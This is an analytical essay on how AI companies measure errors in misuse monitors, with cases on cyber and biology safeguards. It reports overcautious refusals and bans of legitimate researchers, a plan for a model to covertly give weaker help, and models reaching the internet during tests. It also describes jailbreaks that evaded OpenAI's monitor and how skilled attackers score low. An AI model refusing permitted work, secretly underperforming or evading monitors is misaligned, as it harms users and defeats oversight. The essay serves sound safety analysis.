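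This advantage shrinks when attackers target the monitor itself. Before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI asked testers to find jailbreaks that its monitor would miss. They spent 1,375 hours and made 21 submissions, of which six worked on all the test examples and 14 on most of them. The AI Security Institute took about ten hours to develop a jailbreak that succeeded on 78% of a set of forbidden cyber requests, given up to 200 tries at each. The monitor was not hard to evade, even though its low precision had denied legitimate users many answers.

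OpenAI trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers, "to decorrelate our safeguards". This makes sense for catching attacks, because a harmful answer reaches the user only if both layers fail. If each layer misses 10% of attacks and their errors are independent, 1% get through.

Whether a company wants its checks to share false positives depends on how it combines them. Independence protected legitimate users in the running example because both checks had to agree before the service acted. Here, either layer can stop an answer, so independence increases the number of legitimate requests that are wrongly stopped. If each layer wrongly stops 1% of legitimate requests, together they stop 1% when they make the same mistakes, but nearly 2% when their mistakes are independent.

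The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested Astra with its safeguards in place, counting evasive answers as refusals. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from about 1%. The likelihood ratio of a refusal therefore fell from roughly 66 to 18. This looks more like the effect of a lower threshold than of a better ability to tell the two kinds of request apart.

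### Evidence across an account

Companies also combine evidence from many exchanges. OpenAI writes that serious cyber risk is best assessed by looking at whole operations rather than single actions. With GPT-5.3-Codex, it introduced a system that records strikes against an account and can escalate it to expert reviewers.

OpenAI initially used signals about users to decide when to switch them to a weaker model. A month later, OpenAI announced in its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) that it had stopped doing this for cybersecurity. It now blocks individual messages in some settings and uses account-level thresholds that can lead to human review. A wrong flag may now block only one message, but it can still count towards the account's threshold. OpenAI acknowledges that its monitoring is likely to flag some important and valuable uses.

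If flags were independent, a few of them would quickly add up to strong evidence. Suppose a detector flags 25% of a malicious user's exchanges and 0.05% of legitimate exchanges, so each flag has a likelihood ratio of 500. If the detector flags both of a new account's first two exchanges, the combined ratio is 250,000. Starting from the running example's odds of 1:99,999, the account has about a 71% chance of being malicious.

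Now suppose all the false flags fall on the 2% of legitimate users who work in sensitive subjects, as in the earlier clustered case. The detector wrongly flags 2.5% of their exchanges, which still averages 0.05% over all legitimate users. The first flag again multiplies the odds that the account is malicious by 500. But any legitimate user who received that flag must work in a sensitive subject, so the second flag multiplies the odds by only 10 (25% / 2.5%). Together, the two flags multiply the odds by 5,000, and the chance that the account is malicious is about 5%.

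The general rule is that each new flag should count only for what it adds to the flags before it:

odds after two flags = odds before × ratio of the first flag × ratio of the second flag, given the first

For a virologist, the last term may be close to 1. If her work leads the detector to flag her questions as often as it would flag an attacker's, even twenty flags don't make it more likely that she is an attacker.

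Exchanges without flags are evidence too. An account with five flags in ten exchanges is far more suspicious than one with five flags in 10,000, although both have five strikes. A service could also compare users with others in the same field. If a virologist has many more flags than other virologists, her profession doesn't explain the difference.

OpenAI's enforcement process looks beyond a count for signs of malicious intent and patterns of escalation towards harmful outcomes. A user who moves from explaining a weakness to attacking a named company's network provides new evidence. But for Astra, OpenAI's examples of such patterns include repeated attempts at large-scale vulnerability research, which some security researchers do for a living.

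Restricting an account can also produce more of the evidence that led to the restriction. When OpenAI assesses an account as higher risk, it makes Astra refuse a wider range of dual-use requests. A researcher on such an account will get more refusals for the same work. If a company counted those refusals as further attempts to get forbidden help, one mistaken risk assessment could push the account towards a ban.

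### Human reviewers

Human reviewers can use context that a classifier lacks, but they are slow. At ten minutes per account, rather than the five assumed earlier, reviewing the full list would take about 16,800 hours. Reviewing only the accounts left after the second check would take about 300 hours if errors are independent, or about 5,100 if the check confirms 30% of the false alarms.

The delay matters as much as the cost. Ten reviewers who each spend 30 hours a week on flagged accounts could review 1,800 accounts a week. The full list would take them 56 weeks, and if they took accounts in random order, a malicious account would wait 28 weeks on average. If a second check shortened the list first, the review would take one week if the two checks' errors were independent and 17 weeks if they shared errors.

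A 28-week wait could use up all the time that OpenAI's safety argument for GPT-5 allows for catching a biological attacker. In its safeguards assessment for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI lists as a remaining risk that false positives create a "needle-in-a-haystack" problem, which can delay the detection of malicious users. Reviewing the highest-scoring accounts first would help if the most dangerous users get the highest scores.

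Some evidence also suggests that reviewers who see mostly innocent accounts may clear malicious ones too. Wolfe and colleagues found in 2005 that people who search images for a target miss it more often when it rarely appears, and later work found the same effect in trained airport screeners. Reading a conversation is a different task, so the size of the effect may differ.

An automated check can therefore improve human review by making real cases less rare among the accounts reviewers see. Suppose reviewers catch 70% of the malicious accounts on a list where almost everyone is innocent, and 90% on a list where nearly half are malicious. They would find 630 of the 900 malicious accounts on the full list, but 729 of the 810 left after the second check. The service would catch 99 more malicious accounts even though the second check discarded 90. These percentages are invented, and the benefit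 would be smaller if the checks shared many errors.

Reviewers may also defer to the monitor. If they read its verdict and reasoning before the conversation, they may find the explanation plausible and confirm the verdict. They then repeat the monitor's errors, and human review improves precision much less than the company expects. Asking reviewers to judge the conversation before they see the verdict would reduce this problem, though they would still know that the account had been flagged.

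Even a careful reviewer has to apply the company's rules, and experts disagree about borderline cases. In another test before the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI asked testers for examples of forbidden content that its monitor had wrongly allowed. The testers spent more than 2,000 hours on this and submitted 279 reports, of which OpenAI's experts confirmed 132. Some of the others may have failed for different reasons, but the testers evidently had trouble predicting what OpenAI would count as forbidden, and a reviewer with ten minutes is unlikely to predict it better.

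Some users can't get a human review at all. OpenAI has agreed not to retain the conversations of certain business customers, and for GPT-5.4 it manually reviews only services without such an agreement. For customers who have one and have not joined the trusted-access programme for cybersecurity, OpenAI relies on automated classifiers to block high-risk messages. The agreement better protects these customers' privacy, but it also means that no reviewer can later read the conversation and find that the classifier was wrong.

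## Estimating errors when the truth is unknown

The calculations so far assumed that the detector's error rates were known. In practice, a company has to estimate them from the accounts it has flagged and a much larger number that nobody has examined. Reviewing the flagged accounts shows how often flags are wrong, but it can't show how much misuse the detector misses, because every missed account is among those nobody has examined.

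In the running example, the detector flags 100,899 accounts. If reviewers examine 1,000 of these at random and judge each one correctly, they should find about nine malicious accounts. That puts precision at about 0.9%, or roughly 900 correct flags. But recall also depends on how many malicious accounts the detector missed. If it missed 100, recall is 90%, and if it missed 9,000, recall is 9%, yet the flagged list would look the same. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) make the same point about social media in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*. A random sample of removed posts is enough to estimate precision, but estimating recall requires searching the posts that stayed up.

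### What flagged accounts can measure

The sample of 1,000 gives an estimate of wrong flags with a much smaller percentage error than its estimate of correct ones. Nine accounts in the sample were malicious, so the 95% confidence interval for precision is about 0.4% to 1.7%. This corresponds to between about 400 and 1,700 correct flags, and between about 99,200 and 100,500 wrong ones. Since almost all of the 100 million accounts are legitimate, the interval for the false-positive rate is about 0.099% to 0.101%.

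Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, uses a similar method to count the posts it wrongly removes. As Meta's *Precision* explains, people relabel samples of removed content, sometimes with a second reviewer and a third to settle disagreements. The first global figures appeared in Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). To turn precision into a count, the company divides its removals into segments, such as kinds of violation, and adds up the mistakes in each. The method in Meta's *False Positive Volume* amounts to:

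false-positive volume = sum over all segments of (removals × (1 − precision))

Estimating precision separately for each segment matters because the segments differ so much in size. Each quarter, Meta acts on hundreds of millions of spam items on Facebook but fewer than 10 million items for violence and incitement. If precision were 99% on 300 million spam removals and 80% on 8 million violence removals, Meta would have made 3 million mistakes on spam and 1.6 million on violence. Overall precision would be 98.5%, and applying that figure to the violence removals would give an estimate of only about 120,000 mistakes.

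When a segment has too few samples, Meta uses the precision of the next larger group. This is reasonable for a platform-wide total but risky for the rarest categories. If an AI company did the same for bioweapons bans, it would estimate their precision from more common violations, where flags are more likely to be correct.

A company that publishes only a flag rate still reveals something about its false positives. Wrong flags are a subset of all flags, so:

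false-positive rate ≤ flag rate / (1 − base rate)

When misuse is rare, the right-hand side is almost equal to the flag rate. Anthropic's newest classifiers flagged 0.05% of exchanges, so on average they wrongly flagged at most about 0.05% of legitimate ones.

The flag rate sets no such limit on recall. In the running example, a detector that made the same 99,999 wrong flags and caught nobody would have a flag rate of 0.100% instead of 0.101%. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an automated gate with a flag rate of zero. The gate failed none of 100 test conversations with an AI agent that takes food and drink orders, but human reviewers found 23 defects in them. The gate could fail a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule, so it checked for almost none of the problems the reviewers were looking for.

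Totals of bans or removals are also poor evidence of recall. In *Content actioned*, Meta warns against treating the total as a measure of how well the company finds violations. Wei and colleagues note that the total can rise because violations have increased, moderation has become stricter or the rules have changed.

### Reviewing accounts without flags

To learn about recall, the company has to look at accounts the detector passed. Suppose reviewers examine 3,000 of them at random and find no misuse. If a share m of the unflagged accounts is malicious, the chance that a sample of n accounts contains none is (1 − m)^n, or roughly e^(−mn). This chance falls to 5% when mn is about 3. A clean sample therefore gives an upper limit, with 95% confidence, of:

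m ≤ 3 / n

This is the rule of three. For 3,000 clean reviews the limit is 0.1%, which for 99.9 million unflagged accounts means up to about 100,000 missed offenders. Since the detector caught 900, the company can be confident only that recall is at least about 1%.

A claim of 90% recall requires evidence that the detector missed no more than 100 malicious accounts, or about one in every million it passed. To get that evidence, the company would have to review about 3 million passed accounts and find no malicious ones. At ten minutes per review, the team of ten reviewers from the previous section would need 32 years. Even then, the company would probably fail if recall were exactly 90%, because a sample of 3 million would contain three malicious accounts on average and have only a 5% chance of containing none. If recall were 99%, that chance would be about 76%.

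Estimating misses is much easier when violations are common. Wei and colleagues tested a simple keyword filter on 1.7 million comments from news sites, 5.9% of which were toxic. The filter caught only 33% of the toxic comments, although its accuracy was nearly 95%. (The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report the "accuracy" of automated moderation, which Wei and colleagues argue should mean precision and recall.) About 4.1% of the comments that the filter passed were toxic. By the usual formula, labeling a random sample of about 2,200 passed comments is enough to estimate that share to within a fifth, which puts recall between 29% and 38%. Reviewers would have to examine about 49 million accounts to estimate the 100 misses in the running example equally well.

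### Shortcuts and what they assume

Reviewers can save work by concentrating on accounts where misses are likely. Wei and colleagues recommend stratified sampling, in which a classifier sorts the unflagged items into groups by score. People label a random sample from each group, and the estimate weights each group by its size. A poor classifier makes the method less efficient but does not bias the estimate, because people supply the labels. In simulations on the news comments, the best version needed about half as many labels as simple random sampling.

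The saving could be larger if most missed accounts scored just below the threshold. If 90 of the 100 were among the million highest-scoring unflagged accounts, reviewers who examined 100,000 of those would find about nine, enough for a rough estimate. But the other 98.9 million accounts might still include another 100 offenders, and ruling that out would again take about 3 million reviews that found no misuse. The company can skip those reviews only by assuming that low-scoring accounts contain almost no misuse, but an attacker who has learned to evade the detector will have a low score.

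A company can avoid searching for real misuse by planting test cases. If it sets up 30 malicious accounts and the detector flags them all, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that recall is at least 90%. These 30 accounts then replace 3 million reviews, provided that they are as hard to detect as real misuse.

Anthropic built a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons with the US National Nuclear Security Administration and tested it on hundreds of synthetic prompts. The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Its overall accuracy of 96.2% implies that only about 27% of the prompts were harmless. Even if there were 900 prompts in total, by the rule of three, the false-positive rate could be as high as about 1.2%, 12 times the rate in the running example.

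On live traffic, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about events in the Middle East. It also caught Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. Their prompts were in effect planted cases, but they were deliberately alarming, and someone who really wanted a weapon might write more carefully.

Collections of red-team attacks can make a detector's recall look too low or too high. Recall will look too low if the collection consists of successful attacks by testers who were rewarded for getting past the detector, and too high if the testers wrote obvious requests.

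A company can also check whether a search finds cases it already knows about. Anthropic did roughly this when it looked for incidents in which its own models had reached the internet during security tests. Its first search missed one incident. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found the four known incidents again and no others. The result is somewhat reassuring, but a scan that misses half of all such incidents would still have about a 6% chance of finding all four.

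Outside tips can help estimate a detector's recall, the share of offenders it catches, because they don't depend on the detector. If 20 tips lead to confirmed offenders and the detector had already flagged 12 of them, its recall is about 60%. This assumes that offenders who attract tips are as easy to detect as the rest, which is doubtful for those who work alone and in secret.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes an eleven-month period when Anthropic's filters did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 scan the contractors' side of all 133 million exchanges. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, and all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and another 30 from the red-teaming, and found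 no clearly concerning misuse.

The scan covered every exchange, but people read only the transcripts that the model flagged, so the conclusion depends on the model's recall. Anthropic could estimate that recall, at least for obvious attacks, by counting how many of the red-teaming transcripts the model failed to flag. In a separate incident on the same platforms, an outside tip led Anthropic to contractors who had exploited a flaw to use its models for unassigned work. One of those models was running without biological filters. Because those filters were missing, Anthropic concluded that other undiscovered problems of this kind were more likely than it had thought.

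### Correcting the flag rate

Epidemiologists have a similar problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. Rogan and Gladen published a standard correction in 1978. The derivation in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) starts from the flag rate, which is b × r + (1 − b) × f in the notation used earlier. Solving for the base rate b gives:

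estimated base rate = (flag rate − f) / (r − f)

The correction works well when the thing being counted is common. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) scanned add-ons for AI agents with a detector that flagged 26.1% of them as vulnerable. Its recall was 82.5% and its false-positive rate was 5.8%, so the corrected estimate is 26.5%. If the false-positive rate were really 6.8%, the estimate would fall only to 25.5%.

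In the running example, the flag rate (0.100899%) is barely higher than the false-positive rate (0.1%), and the estimate depends on the difference between them. A small error in the false-positive rate can therefore greatly change the estimate.

| Assumed false-positive rate | Estimated number of malicious accounts |
|---|---|
| 0.090% | About 12,100 |
| 0.099% | About 2,100 |
| 0.100% | 1,000 |
| 0.101% | About −110 |
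| 0.110% | About −10,100 |

A negative number of offenders is meaningless, as *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which applies the correction to overlaps between peer reviews, replaces negative estimates with zero. For a misuse detector, a zero obtained this way would not be evidence that misuse is absent.

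The company would need a separate test set of about 38 million accounts that it knew to be legitimate to measure the false-positive rate to within 1% of its value. It could get similar accuracy from the 1,000 flagged accounts that its reviewers examined. But those reviews already give the number of correct flags, and the correction then only divides that number by recall, which the company does not know. The result is about 1,000 malicious accounts if the company assumes 90% recall and about 10,000 if it assumes 9%.

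Applying the correction only where cases are common helps keep it stable. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) looked for mentions of pregnancy and fetal harm in police reports of car crashes. It found that at a base rate near one in a thousand, the corrected count is meaningless unless the false-positive rate is almost zero, so it corrected only the figures for reports that an earlier search had picked out. An AI company could do the same for accounts that discuss dangerous viruses, but the estimate would miss attackers who avoided or disguised the subject.

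A weak detector also makes the estimate unstable, even when misuse is common. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that if the detector's recall is only slightly higher than its false-positive rate, the denominator is close to zero. If the detector flags nothing, as in the ordering system that Zhang and colleagues studied, the formula gives an estimate of zero or less, however many defects there are.

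### When the transcript does not reveal intent

All of these methods assume that a reviewer can tell from reading a conversation whether it is misuse. For dual-use work, that may depend on the user's intent, which the user may never state. OpenAI gives this as a reason for training GPT-5 to judge whether an answer is safe rather than whether the user means harm. That avoids the problem when the only decision is how to answer, but a company that bans someone for seeking a weapon is making a claim about that person's intent.

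Precision can depend heavily on what the label describes. Suppose a monitor blocks 100 answers, 90 of which contain forbidden detail and five of which would have gone to people who meant harm. Its precision is 90% if the label describes the content and 5% if it describes the user. Anthropic deliberately blocks a "safety margin" of requests that resemble dangerous ones, and acknowledges that many of these are harmless uses it would prefer to allow. Blocking a harmless request is a false positive even when the classifier worked as Anthropic intended.

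People who investigate child abuse images have the same difficulty. Levy and Robinson, then technical directors at British intelligence and cybersecurity agencies, write in *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (2022) that many people share an illegal image in disgust or misplaced humour, and that an offender may share the same image. A new account that contacts many apparent children and gets mostly rejections may belong to someone grooming them or to a spammer. In 2021 Britain's National Crime Agency received 102,842 reports from the American clearing house for such material and passed 20,038 to local police. Some reports were incomplete, and investigation showed that others didn't involve child abuse. The police could find out by questioning people and searching their devices, which a reviewer at an AI company can't do.

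Reviewing more conversations does not solve this problem, because reviewers will pass any attacker who writes exactly what a legitimate researcher would write. Three million clean reviews would put an upper bound only on the number of attackers whom reviewers can recognize from their conversations.

### Errors in the labels

Reviewers also make mistakes when the transcript contains everything they need. Zhang and colleagues had two people independently look for defects in 80 conversations. One found defects in 15 and the other in nine, with eight in common. They agreed on 90% of the conversations, but mainly because most had no defects. In seven of the eight disagreements, one reviewer found a real defect that the other missed.

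When misuse is rare, even a small error rate among reviewers can badly distort an estimate of recall. In the running example, suppose reviewers recognise every malicious account but wrongly label 1% of legitimate ones as malicious. They would add about 1,000 false offenders to the 900 real ones among the flagged accounts, so precision would appear to be 1.9% instead of 0.9%. They would also add about a million false offenders to the 100 real ones among the unflagged accounts, so recall would appear to be 0.2% instead of 90%.

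Reviewers who miss malicious accounts can cause the opposite error. If they recognise 90% of the malicious accounts that the detector flagged but only 20% of those it passed, they will count 810 catches and 20 misses, and recall will appear to be 98%. This pattern is plausible because subtle attacks are hard for both the detector and the reviewer to recognise. Extra reviewers like the ones Meta uses will correct careless mistakes, but they won't help much if everyone finds the same cases difficult.

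When a detector and a human reviewer disagree, the reviewer may be wrong, so not every disagreement should count as the detector's error. OpenAI compared an automated fact-checker with people and found that the two agreed on 75% of claims. When OpenAI's staff inspected the disagreements, they found that the fact-checker tended to identify more errors correctly than the people did, though checking facts is different from judging misuse.

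The worst labels for testing a detector are those that come from a detector. Suppose the company treats all 100,899 flagged accounts as misuse and all others as legitimate, and uses these labels to test a replacement. An exact copy of the old detector would get perfect scores. A perfect detector, which flagged only the 1,000 malicious accounts, would appear to have a precision of 90% and a recall of 0.9%. If reviewers first removed the wrong flags, its recall would appear to be 100%, but the test would still count the 100 offenders that the old detector had missed as false positives. (Successful appeals would correct only the labels of users who appealed.)

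Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured this kind of contamination in financial data. A program had searched share-index futures for sudden price moves and recorded them as economic announcements. The researchers compared its list with official calendars. When the program searched only the dates of Federal Reserve meetings, its precision was 100%. On the first Friday of each month, when 82% of the dates had a real announcement, its precision was 91%. On a wider range of business days, about 10% of which had one, its precision was 18%.

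Testing the program only on the first two sets of dates would have suggested a precision of about 95% on the third. The perfect score gave no evidence about false positives, because every date in the set that produced it had a real announcement. A coding error had given the program a false-positive rate of about 36%, and Huang and colleagues argue that nobody could have identified the false events from the program's own list. They recommend measuring precision on the data where a detector will run, and using an independent record wherever one exists. For serious misuse of AI, the nearest equivalents to such a record are police investigations and outside tips, which cover only the few cases that someone notices.

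## Legitimate work that looks like misuse

A company's overall false-positive rate, even if measured perfectly, is only an average, and wrong flags can cluster on specialists. If people who work in security or biology send 1% of legitimate requests, an overall rate of 0.05% could mean that the detector wrongly flags 5% of their requests and almost none of anyone else's.

The general relationship is:

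overall false-positive rate = sum over all groups of (group's share of legitimate requests × group's false-positive rate)

No term in this sum can be negative, so a group's rate can be at most the overall rate divided by the group's share of requests. If the overall rate is 0.05%, the maximum is 5% for a group that sends 1% of requests and 50% for one that sends 0.1%. So if virologists sent one request in a thousand, a company could truthfully publish a rate of 0.05% while blocking half of their requests. A random sample would reveal little, because 10,000 legitimate requests would include only about ten from virologists.

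Suppose that 1 million of the 100 million accounts in the running example discuss dangerous viruses or security flaws, and that these include all 1,000 malicious accounts and all 99,999 wrongly flagged ones. Within this group, the detector flags 90% of the malicious accounts and 10% of the legitimate ones, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 9, compared with 900 across all accounts. The remaining factor of 100 comes from recognising the subject. Such a detector is very good at distinguishing virologists from people who want cooking recipes, but much worse at distinguishing virologists from attackers.

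### Security work on OpenAI's models

Security researchers ran into this problem in February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex for its coding agent, Codex. Monitors looked for suspicious activity and sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, an older model that was less capable at hacking. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that intent is hard to judge because a request to "find vulnerabilities in my code" may come from a developer who wants to fix a program or from someone who wants to break into it.

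OpenAI warned developers that the monitors might occasionally flag legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. Affected developers could regain access to the newer model by joining Trusted Access for Cyber, a verification programme OpenAI was piloting. Because the programme would not suit everyone, OpenAI planned to replace most account-level checks with checks on individual requests.

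That change matters most to people who are often wrongly flagged. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of a researcher's requests, she would lose about two good answers in every 40 under request-level checks. If a single flag downgraded her whole account, she would have an 87% chance of losing the better model within 40 requests.

OpenAI has made only part of the change. It soon stopped using signals about users to switch them to a weaker model for cybersecurity, but kept account-level thresholds. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a guide for developers who use its newer security models, still warns that the company may occasionally flag legitimate research, and that a user or a whole business can temporarily lose access.

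### The dispute over reverse engineering

A tool called Reverse Engineer Anything made it easy to use Codex, or Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, for reverse engineering, which means working out how a program or device functions without its source code. Koebler (2026), in *'Reverse Engineer Anything'*, describes people who put new operating systems on their own smart TVs and revived devices that the manufacturers had abandoned. In October 2026, some of them began to complain of refusals, warnings and bans.

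VPNLab.io's *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (2026) dates the first complaint about a Codex ban to 12 October, when a user reported losing a four-year-old account after trying the tool. On 23 October, a user posting as log4j reported a ban that had cost about $500. The user had worked on Samsung TVs and denied ever using Codex to find or exploit vulnerabilities.

Three days later Tarun Gogineni, an engineer at OpenAI, replied on X that "these blocks are mostly accidental and a result of difficult decision boundaries". He added that OpenAI does not prohibit reverse engineering with Codex and that a fix was on its way. A week later, another developer reported a "Cyber Abuse" warning for a security review of their own code.

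Gogineni's reply is fairly strong evidence of false positives, because he works for the company that defines the violation. But it was one engineer's post, and KIberblick's *Coding-Agenten bremsen Reverse Engineering aus* (2026) found no official statement from OpenAI. OpenAI has not said how many accounts it restricted, and nobody outside the company can check what log4j asked Codex to do.

The available evidence fits overly strict filters better than Koebler's argument that AI companies are protecting other large companies from customers who want control of their own devices. Matt Brown, a penetration tester whom Koebler interviewed, said that every block he had seen on reverse engineering belonged to the "cyber" category. He thinks the filters err on the strict side because AI companies are under pressure not to help criminals. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users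 Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads* found no evidence that removing advertisements from TVs had triggered the restrictions. Koebler also mentions the closure of Decomp.wtf, a decompilation project, but according to VPNLab.io, its author blamed objections from other people who decompile games.

A detector has little chance of classifying these cases correctly from the task alone. The software inside a TV is the same whether the owner wants to remove an advert or an attacker wants to break into other people's sets. The cases differ in who owns the device and what happens afterwards, and the conversation may not include either fact.

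### Complaints about Claude's filters

Anthropic's users had made similar complaints. In April, PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that Claude Code had begun to block exploit development and vulnerability analysis that it had allowed days before. Tim Becker, a security researcher, tried to resume several sessions and got the same error each time. If the work had stayed the same, the filter must have changed, but that doesn't show whether the old setting or the new one was wrong.

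More complaints followed the release of Claude Opus 4.7. SC Media's *Anthropic's Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* describes a surge of false positives that users attributed to an updated classifier. But some complaints may have had other causes. In *Opus 4.7 is unusable. every request blocked by anthropic usage policy*, a bug report on the Cursor code editor's forum, a user reported that the model refused everything. A technical fault would explain that better than a classifier mistaking security research for an attack.

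The autumn reports are just as mixed. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude AI blocks video game cloning and reverse-engineering* collected complaints that Claude refused to analyse a Windows crash report, remove unwanted software from a Samsung TV and develop a game's defences against cheating. Around the same time, Anthropic told Claude Code not to recreate specific existing games because copying them could infringe copyright, so a refusal under that instruction is not a cybersecurity filter's error. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic confirms new Claude Code limits to prevent game cloning* also describes Claude blocking a user from reverse engineering a product's activation system, which may have been correct.

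The clearest evidence that specialists get more flags comes from Anthropic's own documentation. According to the passage KIberblick quotes, penetration testing, offensive security and hacking exercises trigger the filters "frequently, often on the first request". When a filter flags a security request to Opus 5.5 or one of the Fable models, the older Opus 4.8 answers it and handles the rest of the session unless the user switches back. Anthropic calls this "expected routing" and says it is not a flag on the account.

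Being switched to a weaker model is much milder than being banned. Jarred Walton, a former Tom's Hardware writer, could keep checking his own software after he switched to Opus 4.8. But one flag can affect a long session, so a researcher who doesn't notice the switch may do hours of work with the weaker model.

Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, described Anthropic's initial plan for Fable 5 to give less effective help with developing advanced language models without telling the user. After an outcry in June 2026, Anthropic apologised and said that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. Without a notice, users who were wrongly flagged could not have known to report the error.

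### The virologists Anthropic banned

Biology raises a harder problem because a company may investigate an account thoroughly and still not know whether the user meant harm. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which working scientists used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. Anthropic banned the accounts but wrote, "We do not assert that they intended harm."

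The first case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant proposal on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain. The researchers planned to find mutations that made the virus more transmissible and better at evading the immune system, build those mutations into infectious copies, and select the most harmful versions in live animals. The results could help people design vaccines or make a more dangerous virus.

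Although the classifier had blocked all the exchanges, Anthropic investigated further. The proposal seemed to come from civilian researchers, but the work was to take place at a military institute. Anthropic found that the request came from a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The platform disguised its location by sending traffic through the United States, and it used a service that did not retain conversations. Its developers also built a way to use another company's model for requests that Claude would refuse.

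Anthropic banned the accounts and helped take down the networks behind them, but the operator regained access within days. The chikungunya research continued, and Claude later helped edit its results, which now described the changes to the virus mainly as losses of function. Anthropic inferred that the project had gone beyond a funding proposal.

The other four cases differed in how much the classifiers blocked and what the users concealed.

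| Research | What the classifiers did | Why Anthropic was suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Kept the work on Anthropic's weakest models | The user hid behind a rented server and an anonymous email address |
| How orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, evade immunity | Did not block it | The account belonged to a reseller with over a dozen customers |
| A catalogue of venom molecules and a program to optimise them | Mostly allowed it | The user evaded a regional block, and the state supported the research |
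| Redesigning toxins by computer | Mostly allowed it | The user asked Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports |

The concealment counted against these users, but some of it is weak evidence of harmful intent. Anyone in a country that Anthropic does not serve has to disguise their location to use Claude. If harmless and harmful researchers there do this equally often, the disguise has a likelihood ratio of 1 and does not help distinguish them. A user's location is a less plausible explanation for the vague progress reports, though a scientist might also be vague to protect unpublished results or follow secrecy rules.

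Anthropic argues that openly malicious requests usually come from unsophisticated people, while capable people use the ambiguity of biology to maintain "plausible deniability". This is credible, but it means an innocent explanation does little to clear anyone. Even questioning the researchers might not settle the matter, because they may not know what their work is for. Anthropic points to Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of scientists, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work.

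### Whether a flag is false when intent is unknown

Whether the chikungunya case was a false positive depends on what Anthropic was trying to detect. If the classifier was meant to detect dangerous content, the block was correct. If the aim was to stop people in certain countries from using Claude, the bans were correct too, and Anthropic says the bans in both toxin cases were for evading its regional rules. But if the aim was to detect users who sought to cause severe harm, nobody outside the research programme knows whether these users did.

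A company that reports precision for severe misuse therefore needs a third category for uncertain cases. Suppose reviewers examine 100 flagged biology accounts and find that 5 were clearly malicious, 55 were clearly legitimate and 40 could be either. Precision is then between 5% and 45%. A single figure would hide how the company classified the 40 uncertain accounts.

Blocking the content can be reasonable even if the user is harmless, because some risks don't depend on the user's intentions. Anthropic notes that the bird flu research could lead to a damaging laboratory accident and would produce knowledge that other people could use.

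Anthropic deliberately allowed most of the toxin research, because the classifier is meant to keep novices away from known weapons and these users were studying new compounds that could become either medicines or poisons. A stricter classifier would also have blocked people trying to develop painkillers. Anthropic concluded that the only safe way to offer advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users.

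### How verification changes the odds

Trusted access adds information that the conversation lacks. If a company checks who a user is and where she works, it can start from lower odds that she is malicious:

odds after verification = odds before × (share of malicious users who pass / share of legitimate users who pass)

In the group of 1 million accounts that discuss dangerous subjects, the odds that an account is malicious are 1:999. Suppose half of the legitimate users pass verification, but only 1% of the malicious ones do. The odds for a verified account fall to about 1:50,000. If the company stopped acting on flags against verified accounts, it would still catch 891 malicious accounts instead of 900, and it would wrongly act against about 50,000 legitimate accounts instead of 100,000.

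The main argument for trusted access is that it lets a company give specialists back much of the access they lost to the filters while keeping the general threshold where it is. Raising the threshold for everyone would also reduce false positives, but it would help attackers who never apply for verification.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example in which a user asked for code to exploit a published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. The standard service either flagged the chat or refused. The version for verified defenders wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on, but refused when the user asked to try it on a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offers only to a smaller set of users after stronger verification, wrote a tool for attacking live targets, though in the example the tool broke into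 only a local test server.

The same post lists reverse engineering as work for which verified users get fewer refusals. OpenAI's rules may therefore permit an ordinary customer to examine a TV, as Gogineni said, while its filters are more likely to stop that customer than a verified professional.

### What credentials can prove

Verification works well only if few malicious users pass. If 20% of them passed instead of 1%, the company in the example would catch only 720 of the 1,000 malicious accounts if it ignored flags on verified ones. The odds that a verified account is malicious would be about 1:2,500, which is 20 times higher than if 1% passed.

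A credential can show that someone is a virologist, but it does not rule out harm. The bird flu researcher worked in what Anthropic called a credible institutional context, so proof of employment would mostly have confirmed what Anthropic already believed. Rejecting the researcher because of their country or institution might have reduced the risk, but it would also have excluded harmless colleagues.

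Security credentials have the same weakness. Anthropic's report describes a criminal who claimed to have collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two companies the criminal had also broken into and extorted. An honest independent researcher might offer a record of such rewards as proof of good faith.

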